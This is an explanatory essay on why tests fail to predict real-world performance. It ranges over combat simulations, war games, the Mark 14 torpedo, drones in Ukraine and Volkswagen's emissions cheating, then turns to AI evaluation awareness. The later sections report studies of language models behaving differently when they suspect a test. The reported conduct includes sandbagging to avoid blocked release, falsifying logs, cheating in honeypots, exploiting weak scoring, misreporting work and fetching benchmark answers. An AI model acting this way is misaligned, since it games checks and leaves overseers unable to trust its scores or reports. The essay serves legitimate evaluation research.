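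Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers keep using simulated users, which are fast and repeatable, to compare many agents. Developers should then have people try a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain, and report whether the ranking holds. The test with people can't be very small, because if two agents each succeed about 65% of the time and each has 100 separate conversations, the margin of error on the difference between them is about 13 points. Narrowing it to 5 points takes about 700 conversations per agent.

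## Combat simulations and an enemy who adapts

Real customers may be less polite than simulated ones, but they seldom study an AI agent to find out how to beat it. An enemy does, so a test against a fixed opponent can be accurate when it is run and still mislead once the enemy adapts.

Suppose records of rock-paper-scissors show that an opponent plays rock 60% of the time, paper 20% and scissors 20%. A win scores 1 and a loss scores −1. Always playing paper then earns

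0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.4

points a round, more than any other strategy. Once the opponent notices and switches to scissors, paper loses every round. The transfer gap is 1.4 points, although the records were correct.

Choosing rock, paper or scissors with equal probability earns 0 on average against any opponent, so nobody can exploit it. It does worse than always playing paper in the simulation, but paper is the better choice only if the chance that the opponent has adapted is below 0.4/1.4, or about 29%. The simulation lemma can't bound this loss because it compares two worlds whose rules don't change in response to the strategy.

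### When acting on a model changes what it described

The economist Robert Lucas made a similar point about government policy in 1976, now known as the *Lucas critique*. Suppose unemployment follows the rule

unemployment = 5% − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

and people have long expected inflation of 2%. Past data then suggest that a government can cut unemployment to 3% by letting inflation rise to 6%. If it does so, workers and companies come to expect 6%, and unemployment returns to 5% with the higher inflation still in place. The old data reflected people's behaviour under the old policy, so they were a poor guide to the new one. A model that includes how people form their expectations can do better.

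In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues studied the same feedback in machine learning and called it *performative prediction*. Suppose a navigation app forecasts the travel time on a road, and a high forecast sends drivers elsewhere:

actual time = 50 − 0.5 × forecast

If the app forecasts 20 minutes, so many drivers choose the road that the trip takes 40. After retraining on that result, the app forecasts 40, and the trip takes 30. The next forecasts are 30, 35 and 32.5, and they eventually settle at about 33.3. That is the only forecast that is still right after drivers react to it. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles this way when the reaction is weak enough and the loss function is well behaved. If each extra minute in the forecast cut the actual time by more than a minute, the errors would grow with every round.

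An opponent wants the other side's prediction to fail, whereas drivers don't care whether a traffic forecast is right. If two rock-paper-scissors players each retrain to beat the other's latest move, a player who starts with paper switches to rock, then scissors, then back to paper, and keeps cycling. Developers of game-playing AI therefore train each new version against a collection of opponents, including earlier versions.

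### From simulated dogfights to a real jet

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the AlphaDogfight Trials in 2019 and 2020 to see whether AI agents could learn close-range air combat. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes the simulator that the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built for the contest. The laboratory trained its own agents against saved earlier versions, mostly those of similar skill. DeMay and colleagues thought this variety was necessary to prevent overfitting to one opponent.

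Heron Systems, a small company, trained its agent Falco against 102 other agents in billions of simulated fights. On August 20, 2020, Falco beat an experienced F-16 pilot, call sign Banger, five fights to none. The runner-up, from Lockheed Martin, also had a 5–0 record against a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course.

The simulator made the task easier in several ways. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, who built the Lockheed agent, explain that it received the opponent's exact position, speed and orientation, with no sensor noise. There was also no gun. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was inside a narrow cone in front of its nose, between 500 and 3,000 feet away. At a distance of d feet, the damage per second was

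(3,000 − d) / 2,500

which is 1 at 500 feet and 0.2 at 2,500 feet. The agent never had to decide when to fire, allow for a bullet's flight time or save ammunition. Aviation Week's *DARPA* adds that Banger sat in a chair with a virtual-reality headset, and so was also spared the physical strain of hard turns.

Air Force training rules forbid pilots to pass within 500 feet of each other or to take gunshots at angles of more than 135 degrees. These rules weren't part of the simulation, and both sides broke them routinely. Banger said that years of following the rules had made such moves uncomfortable, and that the AI exploited this. Since the rules wouldn't apply in a war, the result partly reflects a weakness in how pilots train.

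Unlike Falco, Banger could learn during the contest. In the fifth fight he took the combat down towards the minimum altitude. Heron's earlier agents had lost almost half of their defensive situations by flying below that limit. Heron had since trained Falco to avoid this, and Falco won again. But the five fights took only about ten minutes in total, so Banger had little time to look for another weakness.

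With more time, an opponent can find weaknesses even in a superhuman player, as research on the board game Go shows. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program whose settings they kept fixed. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, although it played poorly against ordinary opponents. A strong amateur learned its strategy and beat KataGo without a computer's help. Later defenses stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attack programs still beat KataGo.

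Pope and colleagues found that their results depended on the opponent. One part of their agent, trained to shoot cautiously, averaged 28 wins against the most aggressive opponents and 22 against the most defensive ones. A part trained to shoot aggressively did slightly better against defensive opponents. The hardware also affected results. The same network gave outputs that differed by about 0.000001 on a different type of graphics chip. At 50 commands a second, these differences sometimes grew until a win became a loss, so the team rounded the network's inputs and outputs.

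AI agents in DARPA's ACE programme first flew a real jet in December 2022, a modified F-16 called the X-62A that carries a safety pilot. *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (DARPA, 2023) reports no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". The opponents and weapons on those flights were still simulated.

The agents had consistently beaten people in simulations that had no rule against overloading the airframe, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. Engineers had to add such a rule before the agents could fight piloted aircraft. They also wrote safety rules into the AI pilot, sometimes changing the flight software within a day (Breaking Defense, 2024). *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports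 more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 flights.

The X-62A also has an older protection system. The Air Current reports that this system monitors more than 200 limits and, if the aircraft approaches one, disconnects the experimental software, steadies the jet and returns control to a person.

The first fights against piloted F-16s took place in September 2023. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour, and the safety pilots never had to switch the AI off. The Air Force classified the results. In *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard*, Copp (2024) reported that some versions of the AI were already beating human pilots in the air, but gave no scores. The test teams fed data from the flights back into the simulator for further training.

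The ability to fly and manoeuvre therefore transferred, after substantial changes. But the X-62A kept one of the simulator's greatest advantages. Search (2025), an Air Force test pilot, points out in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* that the agent still received its opponent's data directly, as fewer than 100 numbers. In combat it would have to work out that data from radar and other sensors, which can lose a target or report a threat that isn't there. The flights also included no jamming and no uncooperative opponents.

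A later project, Have Remy, tested missile evasion in the same aircraft. The engineers trained dozens of agents in simplified simulations with random variations, and flew at least five of them in about six flights in late 2025. Aerospace America reports that the participants agreed the method had carried over to real flight. Most manoeuvres were expected, but to go left, one agent banked right and pushed the nose down, which lifted the crew out of their seats. The missiles were simulated, so the flights tested how well the agents handled a real aircraft but not whether they could evade a real missile.

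### Millennium Challenge 2002

In a war game, people command the opposing side, so the enemy can adapt if the organisers allow it. Millennium Challenge 2002 cost $250 million and combined computer simulations with 13,500 real troops. It was meant to assess new American ideas about fighting a fast, well-informed war in 2007. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the enemy side, Red, against the American side, Blue.

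Van Riper expected Blue to attack, so he struck first. Zenko (2015), in *Millennium Challenge*, describes a barrage of missiles from the ground, low-flying aircraft and commercial ships, while speedboats loaded with explosives attacked. Red sank 19 ships, including an aircraft carrier, in five to ten minutes, and the organisers then refloated the fleet.

Van Riper set out his complaints in a secret report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002). Nate Jones requested it in 2013, but the government did not release it until 2024 (National Security Archive, 2024). The exercise's controllers ruled that Red had destroyed just four ships, none of them a major warship. Van Riper wrote that the controllers had "re-engineered" the losses to leave Blue enough ships to continue.

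Red could only defend itself at night, while Blue could also attack. Blue fired 117 missiles at incoming ballistic missiles, but it would have had only 50 even if the Navy's first batch had arrived a year early. From July 29 the exercise director sent orders directly to Red's staff, and Van Riper concluded that Blue no longer faced a "thinking and adaptive enemy". Zenko adds that the controllers made Red put its air defences in the open and forbade it to shoot at Blue's transport aircraft as they landed troops.

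General Buck Kernan, who ran Millennium Challenge, replied at a press briefing that Van Riper had treated an experiment as if it were an exercise (*Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned*, 2002). The organisers had large transport aircraft for only 36 hours and about 17 days for the whole experiment. If Red had spread chemical weapons over a landing zone, a real commander would have waited or gone elsewhere, but the organisers didn't have time to do either.

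Kernan also argued that the simulation had helped Red. The real ships taking part had to stay in training lanes near the coast, and the software moved the simulated fleet to match. In a war the Navy would have stayed beyond the horizon. The organisers had also turned off some of the simulated ships' defences, because the defences kept firing at simulated civilian traffic.

Van Riper acknowledges in his report another fault that favoured Red, which prevented Blue's missiles from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. When the retired naval officer who had assessed the damage removed every hit by those missiles, Blue's losses fell by only one ship. That correction doesn't account for the fleet's position or its missing defences, so nobody can tell from this attack how a real fleet would have fared.

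Kernan had good reason to refloat the ships, since thousands of troops were waiting to train. But Blue's later success isn't evidence that its ideas would work against an opponent who could act freely. Kernan denied that anyone had decided the outcome in advance, but according to the later official report, which Zenko quotes, the organisers had restricted Red until "the end state was scripted".

Zenko writes that officials claimed to have validated every major concept. Kernan was more cautious at the briefing, saying that only two of the four main concepts were ready to go forward. He also said he would prefer to test such ideas mainly in simulation, where the organisers can stop, reset and repeat a fight without wasting the troops' time. That way, the organisers could have let Red play freely in several runs and staged the landing separately.

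### Combat models on a "base of sand"

Letting the opponent act freely would not have fixed the flaws in the simulations themselves. In 1991 Paul Davis and Donald Blumenthal of RAND wrote that many of the Pentagon's combat models stood on a "base of sand". They argued that the military was investing in faster, better-connected simulations but showed far too little interest in whether the models described war correctly.

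One of the oldest combat models shows how much can depend on a number that nobody has measured well. In 1916 the engineer Frederick Lanchester published equations in which each side loses fighters at a rate proportional to the number of enemies still shooting. If a and b are the effectiveness of each fighter in armies A and B, A wins when

a × A² > b × B²

Suppose A has 1,000 soldiers and B has 1,200. A wins if its soldiers are more than 1.44 times as effective as B's. At a ratio of 1.6, A destroys B and has 316 soldiers left. At 1.3, B destroys A and has 374 left. If the evidence is consistent with both ratios, the model can't predict the winner, however powerful the computer. The model also keeps each army's effectiveness constant, so neither army learns during the battle.

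James Hodges, also at RAND, answered in 1991 that even a bad model has uses, such as keeping track of many details or suggesting ideas to test elsewhere. It can also support a decision if its errors are known to run in one direction. For example, if a simulation makes everything easier than real combat and a plan still fails in it, planners have good reason to reject the plan.

In 1993 Steven Bankes proposed running a doubtful model under many combinations of assumptions instead of using it to make one forecast. In the example, planners would learn that A needs an advantage of at least 1.44 per soldier, and could then consider how likely that is. Davis later developed this approach too. The approach makes the uncertainty visible, but planners still have to think of the enemy's possible responses and include them.

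### The torpedo that passed its tests

A weapon can also fail in combat even if the enemy doesn't adapt. American submarines entered the Second World War with the Mark 14 torpedo. Torpedoes were expensive, so the Navy did most of its testing with reusable exercise versions that floated at the end of their run. The exercise heads were lighter than armed warheads, and the armed torpedoes ran deeper.

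The torpedo's depth gauge was also in the wrong place. It measured water pressure near the tail, where the flow of water past the torpedo lowered the pressure and made the torpedo seem shallower than it was. The Navy's testers checked the depth with a separate recorder, but its position caused the same error. If both instruments read 10 feet too shallow, a torpedo set to run at 10 feet would run at 20 while both showed 10.

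Submarine captains reported torpedoes passing under their targets, and the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance blamed the crews. In June 1942 Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood had torpedoes with heads of the proper weight fired through a fishing net off Western Australia. The holes averaged about 11 feet below the set depth. The net recorded depth without using a pressure gauge, so it could reveal an error that the two instruments shared.

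Correcting the depth exposed other faults. The torpedo had a magnetic trigger that should have set it off under a ship's keel. But the Earth's magnetic field in the Pacific differs from the field off New England, where the Navy had developed the torpedo, and many exploded early or not at all. When captains relied on direct hits instead, the firing pin often jammed if the torpedo struck squarely, so a well-aimed shot was more likely to fail than one that hit at an angle. The Navy did not fix the last of these faults until the autumn of 1943.

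### Drones in Ukraine

The Mark 14 torpedo passed its tests but failed in combat. Public records show this pattern less clearly for the best-known Western AI drones in Ukraine, partly because some of them also failed tests.

The American company Anduril sent about 40 Ghost reconnaissance drones to Ukraine in 2022 and about 100 Altius drones, which can carry explosives, in 2023. Russian forces were jamming the radio and satellite signals that drones rely on. According to DroneXL's summary of a Reuters investigation, four sources said Anduril had misunderstood how jamming and terrain would affect its drones. Anduril's spokesperson replied that "everyone was having problems" with jamming.

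Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* describes a longer answer, in which the company said both drones had struggled early in the war, when jamming left many drones with hit rates of only 10% to 15%. Anduril redesigned the Ghost after feedback from Ukraine and says the new version passed the American government's tests against jamming.

In November 2025, two Altius drones crashed during US Air Force tests in Florida, one after falling 8,000 feet. Anduril called such crashes isolated examples among thousands of tests a year and said that failures help it find faults. That is reasonable, since a test programme with no failures may be too easy. But Anduril gave no overall success rate for the Altius, so outsiders can't tell whether the crashes were unusual.

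Its record in Ukraine is also disputed. OECD's *Anduril's AI-Powered Drones and Weapons Fail in Tests and Combat*, an AI-generated summary of press coverage, includes reports that Ukrainian forces stopped using the company's drones. The British defence ministry, which is paying for more Altius drones, says the Ukrainian navy is satisfied with them.

The German company Helsing agreed in 2024 to supply 4,000 HF-1 strike drones, which it made with a Ukrainian partner. Kyiv Post, citing a Bloomberg report on a German defence ministry presentation from November 2025, wrote that Helsing had delivered about half of the HF-1s and that 40% of those were still in storage. It added that only 25% of the newer HX-2 drones launched successfully in front-line tests by a Ukrainian regiment, and that both models lacked parts needed for their promised AI functions.

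Helsing rejected many of these findings, including the high rate of failed launches, and said it was confident that the HX-2's test performance would "translate well into high hit rates on the battlefield". The ministry said its leadership had not reviewed or approved the presentation.

Reporters from DW, Germany's international broadcaster, later watched a Ukrainian crew use an HX-2 near Pokrovsk (*AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line*, 2026). The motor failed to start at first, and clouds then made navigation so difficult that the crew gave up. On its next mission, in better weather, the crew hit a truck. Helsing said that too few HX-2s had flown at the front for a fundamental assessment, and that it was adapting them to Russia's constantly changing jamming.

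A sergeant in the same unit said the HF-1 had also done poorly at first, but that Helsing had improved it and it now hit more than half of its targets in that area. An early failure rate can therefore be out of date within months, though the newer hit rate comes from one unit.

None of these records can be used to measure the gap between test and combat performance, because neither company has published test results that outsiders could compare with combat. If only a quarter of the HX-2s launched, the Ukrainian tests revealed a fault before wider use, as tests are meant to. That result would be evidence that Helsing's own tests were too optimistic only if the drones had launched reliably in them.

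*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that software on Ukrainian drones recognises targets from an average of 1 kilometre away in combat and up to 2 kilometres in the best conditions. An average and a maximum aren't directly comparable, so the figures don't show that combat halves the range. But a shorter range can cause an attack to fail. If jamming cuts the pilot's radio link 1.5 kilometres from the target, a drone that recognised the target at 2 kilometres can continue by itself, while one that needs to be within 1 kilometre may never find it.

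CSIS also reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of strikes from about 10–20% to about 70–80%, and that one or two drones can now do what once took eight or nine. The two claims roughly agree, since a hit takes about eight drones on average at a 12% success rate and 1.3 at 75%. These figures rest largely on interviews with Ukrainian officers and manufacturers, and the manufacturers have products to sell. Still, they are a reason not to conclude from Altius and the HX-2 that AI guidance fails in combat.

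Ukraine's defence ministry and Brave1, a state body that supports military technology, have held large trials of drones that find and strike moving ground targets by themselves. OECD's *Ukraine Tests and Deploys AI-Guided Autonomous Drones in Military Operations*, another short AI-generated summary, reports that systems from six of the seven companies passed and that the organisers recommended buying them. It says AI-guided drones have already made strikes more frequent and effective.

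The summary doesn't give the number of attempts, the pass mark or the amount of jamming, so readers can't calculate an expected hit rate from the result. Russian forces will also change their camouflage and jamming in response to whichever drones Ukraine buys. CSIS notes that recognition software therefore needs a steady supply of new battlefield data. The six systems will need new tests for the same reason.

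## Systems that behave differently when tested

A test can mislead because an enemy adapts after it is over, or because the system being tested behaves differently during the test than in use, as hundreds of thousands of Volkswagen diesel cars did.

American regulators approve new cars partly on the basis of laboratory measurements. A driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds while the car stays in place on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that turn under its wheels. Volkswagen's software detected the test by checking the steering wheel's position, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. On rollers, for example, the wheels turn at road speed but nobody steers. These inputs "precisely track the parameters of the federal test procedure", according to the official violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*.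 The software turned the full emissions controls on only during the test, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) exposed the difference by measuring emissions on the road. The researchers put portable instruments in a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5 and drove the cars on five routes in California. The two Volkswagens also went through the standard laboratory cycle. The table compares their emissions of nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs, with the legal limit of about 0.043 grams per kilometre.

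| Car | Laboratory | Road |
|---|---|---|
| Jetta | 0.5 times the limit | 15 to 35 times |
| Passat | 0.4 times the limit | 5 to 20 times |
| BMW X5 | Not part of the comparison | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on a mountain route |

The Jetta therefore emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much per kilometre on the road as in the laboratory. Some difference would be normal, because the laboratory cycle has no hills, and the BMW's result on the mountain route shows that hills can raise emissions substantially. But the Jetta was far over the limit on every route, including the highway. The road tests also began with a warm engine, which should have made their results lower, because the laboratory cycle includes a cold start and cold starts usually raise these emissions.

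Thompson and colleagues had tested only three cars, did not generalise beyond them, and could not determine the cause from their measurements. Regulators demanded an explanation, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that the cars had a second set of engine settings for certification tests (DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*). The case eventually covered about 590,000 cars in the United States. Those with 2-litre engines emitted up to 40 times the limit, and those with 3-litre engines up to nine times. In 2017 the company pleaded guilty to criminal charges and agreed to a penalty of $2.8 billion.

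More laboratory tests would not have helped, because every run would have measured settings that drivers never got. The road test worked because it did not match the pattern the software used to detect tests.

### Recognising a test and acting on it

*Evaluation awareness* is an AI system's recognition that it is being tested. Volkswagen employees designed their software to distinguish the test bench from the road, according to Automotive Fleet's report of the Justice Department's account. A language model can develop evaluation awareness without anyone designing it to, because its training text includes descriptions of AI tests and many tests contain clues, such as an invented company whose secrets are suspiciously easy to find.

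A model's recognition that it is being tested distorts a measurement only if it changes how the model behaves. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, uses the term *evaluation invariance* for behaviour that stays the same whether or not a model believes it is being tested. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* also treats what a model believes and how it behaves as separate questions.

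A little algebra shows how the two combine. Let q be the share of test cases in which the model believes somebody is testing it, and r the share of cases in real use in which it believes the same. Let A be its success rate when it believes this, and B its success rate when it doesn't. Then

test score = qA + (1 − q)B

real score = rA + (1 − r)B

transfer gap = (q − r)(A − B)

Suppose a model suspects a test in 40% of test cases and 1% of real ones, and respects safety rules 95% of the time when it suspects a test and 85% when it doesn't. Its test score will then overstate how often it respects the rules in real use by 0.39 × 10, or 3.9 percentage points. Volkswagen's software detected nearly every test and almost never mistook ordinary driving for one, so the gap was almost the whole difference between the two sets of engine settings. The gap disappears if the model behaves the same whether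 or not it suspects a test, or if it suspects one equally often in tests and in real use. A high detection rate in tests is therefore not enough to establish that the scores are misleading.

The formula also assumes that the test resembles real use in every other way. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* describes a model that designs a company's security system in a realistic exercise it believes is real work. The model may still behave differently if its actual job is different. This is an ordinary model gap, which work on evaluation awareness will not close.

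A model may also recognise a test but misjudge its purpose. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI, gives an example in which a test rewards a model for refusing dangerous instructions. The model correctly concludes that it is being tested, but wrongly thinks the test rewards always following instructions, so trying to pass makes it behave worse.

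Such guesses are closely linked to behaviour. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examined the written reasoning of Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on prompts that test safeguards for public safety and national security. When the model treated a prompt as a test of its ability to follow instructions, it complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often than when it treated the prompt as a test of its boundaries. Counting how often a model mentions a test does not distinguish between these two cases.

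### How often models recognise tests

Most counts of how often models recognize tests come from the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Researchers look for remarks such as "This looks like a test of alignment", where alignment means acting as the developers intend. Researchers can also ask the model directly. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an AUROC of 0.83, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.92 for people. A third method is to look for signs of recognition in the network's internal activity, which can reveal awareness that the model doesn't write down.

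| Model | Share of test transcripts | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1–2% | Stated |
| OpenAI's o3, early in reinforcement learning | 2% | Stated |
| The same model, later in reinforcement learning | 20.6% | Stated |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22% | Stated |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58% | Stated |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% | Internal activity |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% | Internal activity |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% | Internal activity |
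| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% | Internal activity |

The figure for Sonnet 3.7 comes from a talk by Marius Hobbhahn of the testing organisation Apollo Research (Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*). The figures for Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 come from the online reference site Longterm Wiki. The tests differed, so small differences between these models mean little. The two o3 figures are a better comparison, because Schoen and Nitishinskaya followed one model through training. That stage of training was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no alignment tests. The model still came to remark on such tests ten times as often, though it never did so in tests of ability.

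The last four rows are from 2026 and use a stricter definition, so the drop from 58% to 32% doesn't mean that awareness fell. According to cheema, an investigator with tools for reading internal activity reviews each transcript, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10. Anthropic counts only transcripts that score 6 or more, which means the signs of awareness are connected to a concrete choice the model made. But cheema objects that the company doesn't report A − B in the formula, which is whether awareness made those choices better or worse, and by how much.

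OpenAI's models show a similar trend. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the company found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, however, found almost no stated awareness in most of the open models it examined. The absence of such statements is weak evidence that a model hasn't noticed a test, since Anthropic's Mythos has shown test-aware behaviour with no trace in its chain of thought, according to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*.

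Much less is known about r, the rate in real use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya looked for *metagaming*, a broader category that covers any reasoning about grading or oversight from outside the task. They confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled conversations from OpenAI's internal use of its coding agent, and in about 0.03% of sampled model turns from ChatGPT. These rates are thousands of times lower than those in many tests, but like the test rates, they include only reasoning that the models wrote down.

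### Lower safety scores in tests than in real work

OpenAI directly compared how AI models behave in tests and in real use, and found that they behaved worse in tests, the opposite of Volkswagen's pattern. This was despite the models recognizing tests often and rarely suspecting one in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) studied agents on long tasks in which they come across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and have to decide what to do. For each safety evaluation, Hsu and Arnesen looked for decisions in production (real use) that depended on a comparable distinction, and compared the success rates.

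All six models in the study succeeded less often in the evaluations than in production, some by a large margin. The transfer gap was therefore negative, meaning the tests made the agents look less safe than they were in real work. The gap was largest for the models that most often wrongly stated what the evaluation was testing.

Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the agents. Telling them only that they were being evaluated produced no significant change. Naming the correct objective raised the success rate substantially, and naming an incorrect one lowered it substantially. According to SEIKOURI's *AI Safety Scores Measure the Exam, Not the Agent*, a commentary by the consultant Markus Brinsa, one model, GPT-6.1 Sol, succeeded 92% of the time when told the test was about respecting warnings and 18% when told it was about resisting prompt injection.

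A *prompt injection* is text planted in a web page or file to give an agent instructions that its user never gave. An agent that expects one has reason to distrust any instruction it finds, possibly including a genuine warning. This distrust is probably why the wrong objective did so much damage. In real work, the agent has no examiner to second-guess and can trust the warning.

The two figures also show how good a model's guesses would have to be. Suppose GPT-6.1 Sol succeeds 85% of the time in real work, always tries to guess the objective in a test, and is affected by its own guesses as strongly as by being told. If it guesses correctly a share c of the time and otherwise settles on prompt injection, its test score is

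92c + 18(1 − c) = 18 + 74c

If 75% of its guesses were correct, it would score 73.5%, well below its real performance. It would need to guess correctly about 91% of the time to reach 85%.

If models behave better when they believe they are being watched, they should score higher in tests than in production, and telling them about the test should raise their test scores further. Neither happened here. But the second result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the models may already have suspected a test. If a model had suspected one in 90% of runs, telling it could change its belief in only the other 10%. Even if it scored 20 points higher when it believed it was being tested, its average score would rise by just two points.

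The test decisions were comparable to those in production but not identical, and test designers tend to look for hard cases, so part of the gap could reflect harder cases in the tests. Naming the correct objective also comes close to giving away the answer, so 92% may overstate how the model performs without a hint. The link between wrong guesses and larger gaps rests on six models that also differ in other ways. Still, the experiment shows that an agent's idea of the objective can change its score a great deal, which makes a single safety score hard to interpret.

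### When models do behave better in tests

Experiments that directly change a model's belief about whether it is being tested give the simple view more support. Hobbhahn reports that models took more covert harmful actions when evaluation awareness was removed and fewer when it was added. Longterm Wiki describes a similar experiment by Anthropic on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suppressing patterns of internal activity associated with things such as fake or suspicious content cut stated awareness from 80% of cases to between 0% and 40%, and misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%. Suppression may have side effects, though, because a model that is worse at noticing suspicious content might also be less careful in a real situation that warrants suspicion.

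*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested a less drastic change, adding one sentence to the prompt. The test was a *honeypot*, which offers the model a tempting chance to cheat, and the added sentence described the environment as part of a benchmark "that measures agent behaviour". With that sentence, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative because it took a couple of days and the comparison used a single environment.

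This result may not contradict OpenAI's. The line in the honeypot hinted at the test's purpose as well as its existence, and a model that knows its behaviour is being measured can easily work out that it shouldn't cheat. OpenAI's plain statement gave no such hint. The models and tasks also differed, so we can't be certain that the hint explains the different results.

Fable 5.2 also did much better on honeypots than on a task that was not built as one. It cheated in about 10% of runs across peralice's honeypots, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. But it exploited accidental flaws in the scoring of an ordinary programming task. peralice's impression was that Fable misreports its work and exploits weak scoring about as often as Opus 5.5 does, although the honeypot results alone would suggest that it cheats about a third as often.

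Test recognition can inflate scores for ability too. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that in some runs of BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the benchmark and obtained its answers. In other tests, recognition goes with lower scores. Schoen and Nitishinskaya used a test in which the model learns that a high score will block its release. Between the end of o3's training for ability and its release, metagaming in this test rose from 23.5% to 54.5% of samples, and misaligned actions, which in this test were deliberately poor answers, rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

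In a test of whether the model would falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7% over the same period. The model may have acquired better motives, or it may have learned not to write its metagaming down. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell which, and the two possibilities lead to very different expectations about real use.

Since the error can run in either direction, developers can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount from every score. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) treats evaluation awareness as a problem of *external validity*, the extent to which a result holds outside the study that produced it. Measuring external validity requires evidence from real use. Hsu and Arnesen write that OpenAI has started to directly track the gap between evaluation and production. The company also replays past conversations with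 new models, partly because the models are less likely to think they are being tested.

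## Checking a simulation against what happened

A developer that replays past conversations with a new model can use the results as a forecast and later find out whether it was right. The same procedure works for any proxy evaluation:

1. Write down what the test predicts for deployment.
2. Deploy the strategy.
3. Measure the outcome in the same way as in the test.
4. Compare the outcome with the forecast and with a simple guess.

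The prediction has to be made before the outcome is known, because people who know the outcome can adjust a simulation until it agrees. Using the same measure in the simulation and in reality keeps differences in measurement out of the transfer gap. The simulation's prediction also has to be compared with a simple guess, because some outcomes are easy to forecast without a simulation. For example, a forecast of a dry day in a desert will nearly always be right. The robot studies that ran the same controllers in simulation and in reality compared the two results, but most didn't check whether the simulation predicted better than a simple guess.

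### Forecasting a chatbot's misbehaviour

In June 2026 OpenAI reported how well it could forecast misbehaviour in ChatGPT. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method, *deployment simulation*:

1. Pick users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
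2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Have another language model, with fixed instructions, count how many replies show each known kind. These rates are the forecast.
5. After the release, run the same count on the new model's real conversations.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5 models, from August 2025 to March 2026. It tracked 20 behaviours, from harassment to inventing facts. The conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and the team left out business accounts and conversations with attached files. The forecasts therefore apply only to that part of ChatGPT's use.

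Only the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were blind. The team registered a first set on March 6, before the release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones on April 20, a day before any of them looked at the outcomes. For the earlier models, they worked out afterwards what the method would have predicted.

In its most favourable result, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases (92%) where a behaviour's real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's existing test, which uses difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave, was right in 7 of the 13 (54%). The simulation was right in all five cases where the two methods disagreed. Three of those cases concerned extremist content, where every model had a perfect score on the difficult prompts, so the existing test predicted no change.

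These 13 cases cover only forbidden content, because the older test doesn't measure the other behaviours. The simulation was right on 84% of large changes across all the behaviours, but nobody knows before a release which changes will be large. Across all 27 cases of forbidden content, regardless of the size of the change, the simulation got the direction right in 20 and the older test in 16.

### Forecasts that were no better than the old rate

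A developer can also forecast without simulation, by assuming that each behaviour will stay as common as it was in the previous model. For GPT-5.4, deployment simulation did no better than this overall. Its forecasts were closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two thirds of the time (p = 0.66).

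The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, as rates per 100,000 replies.

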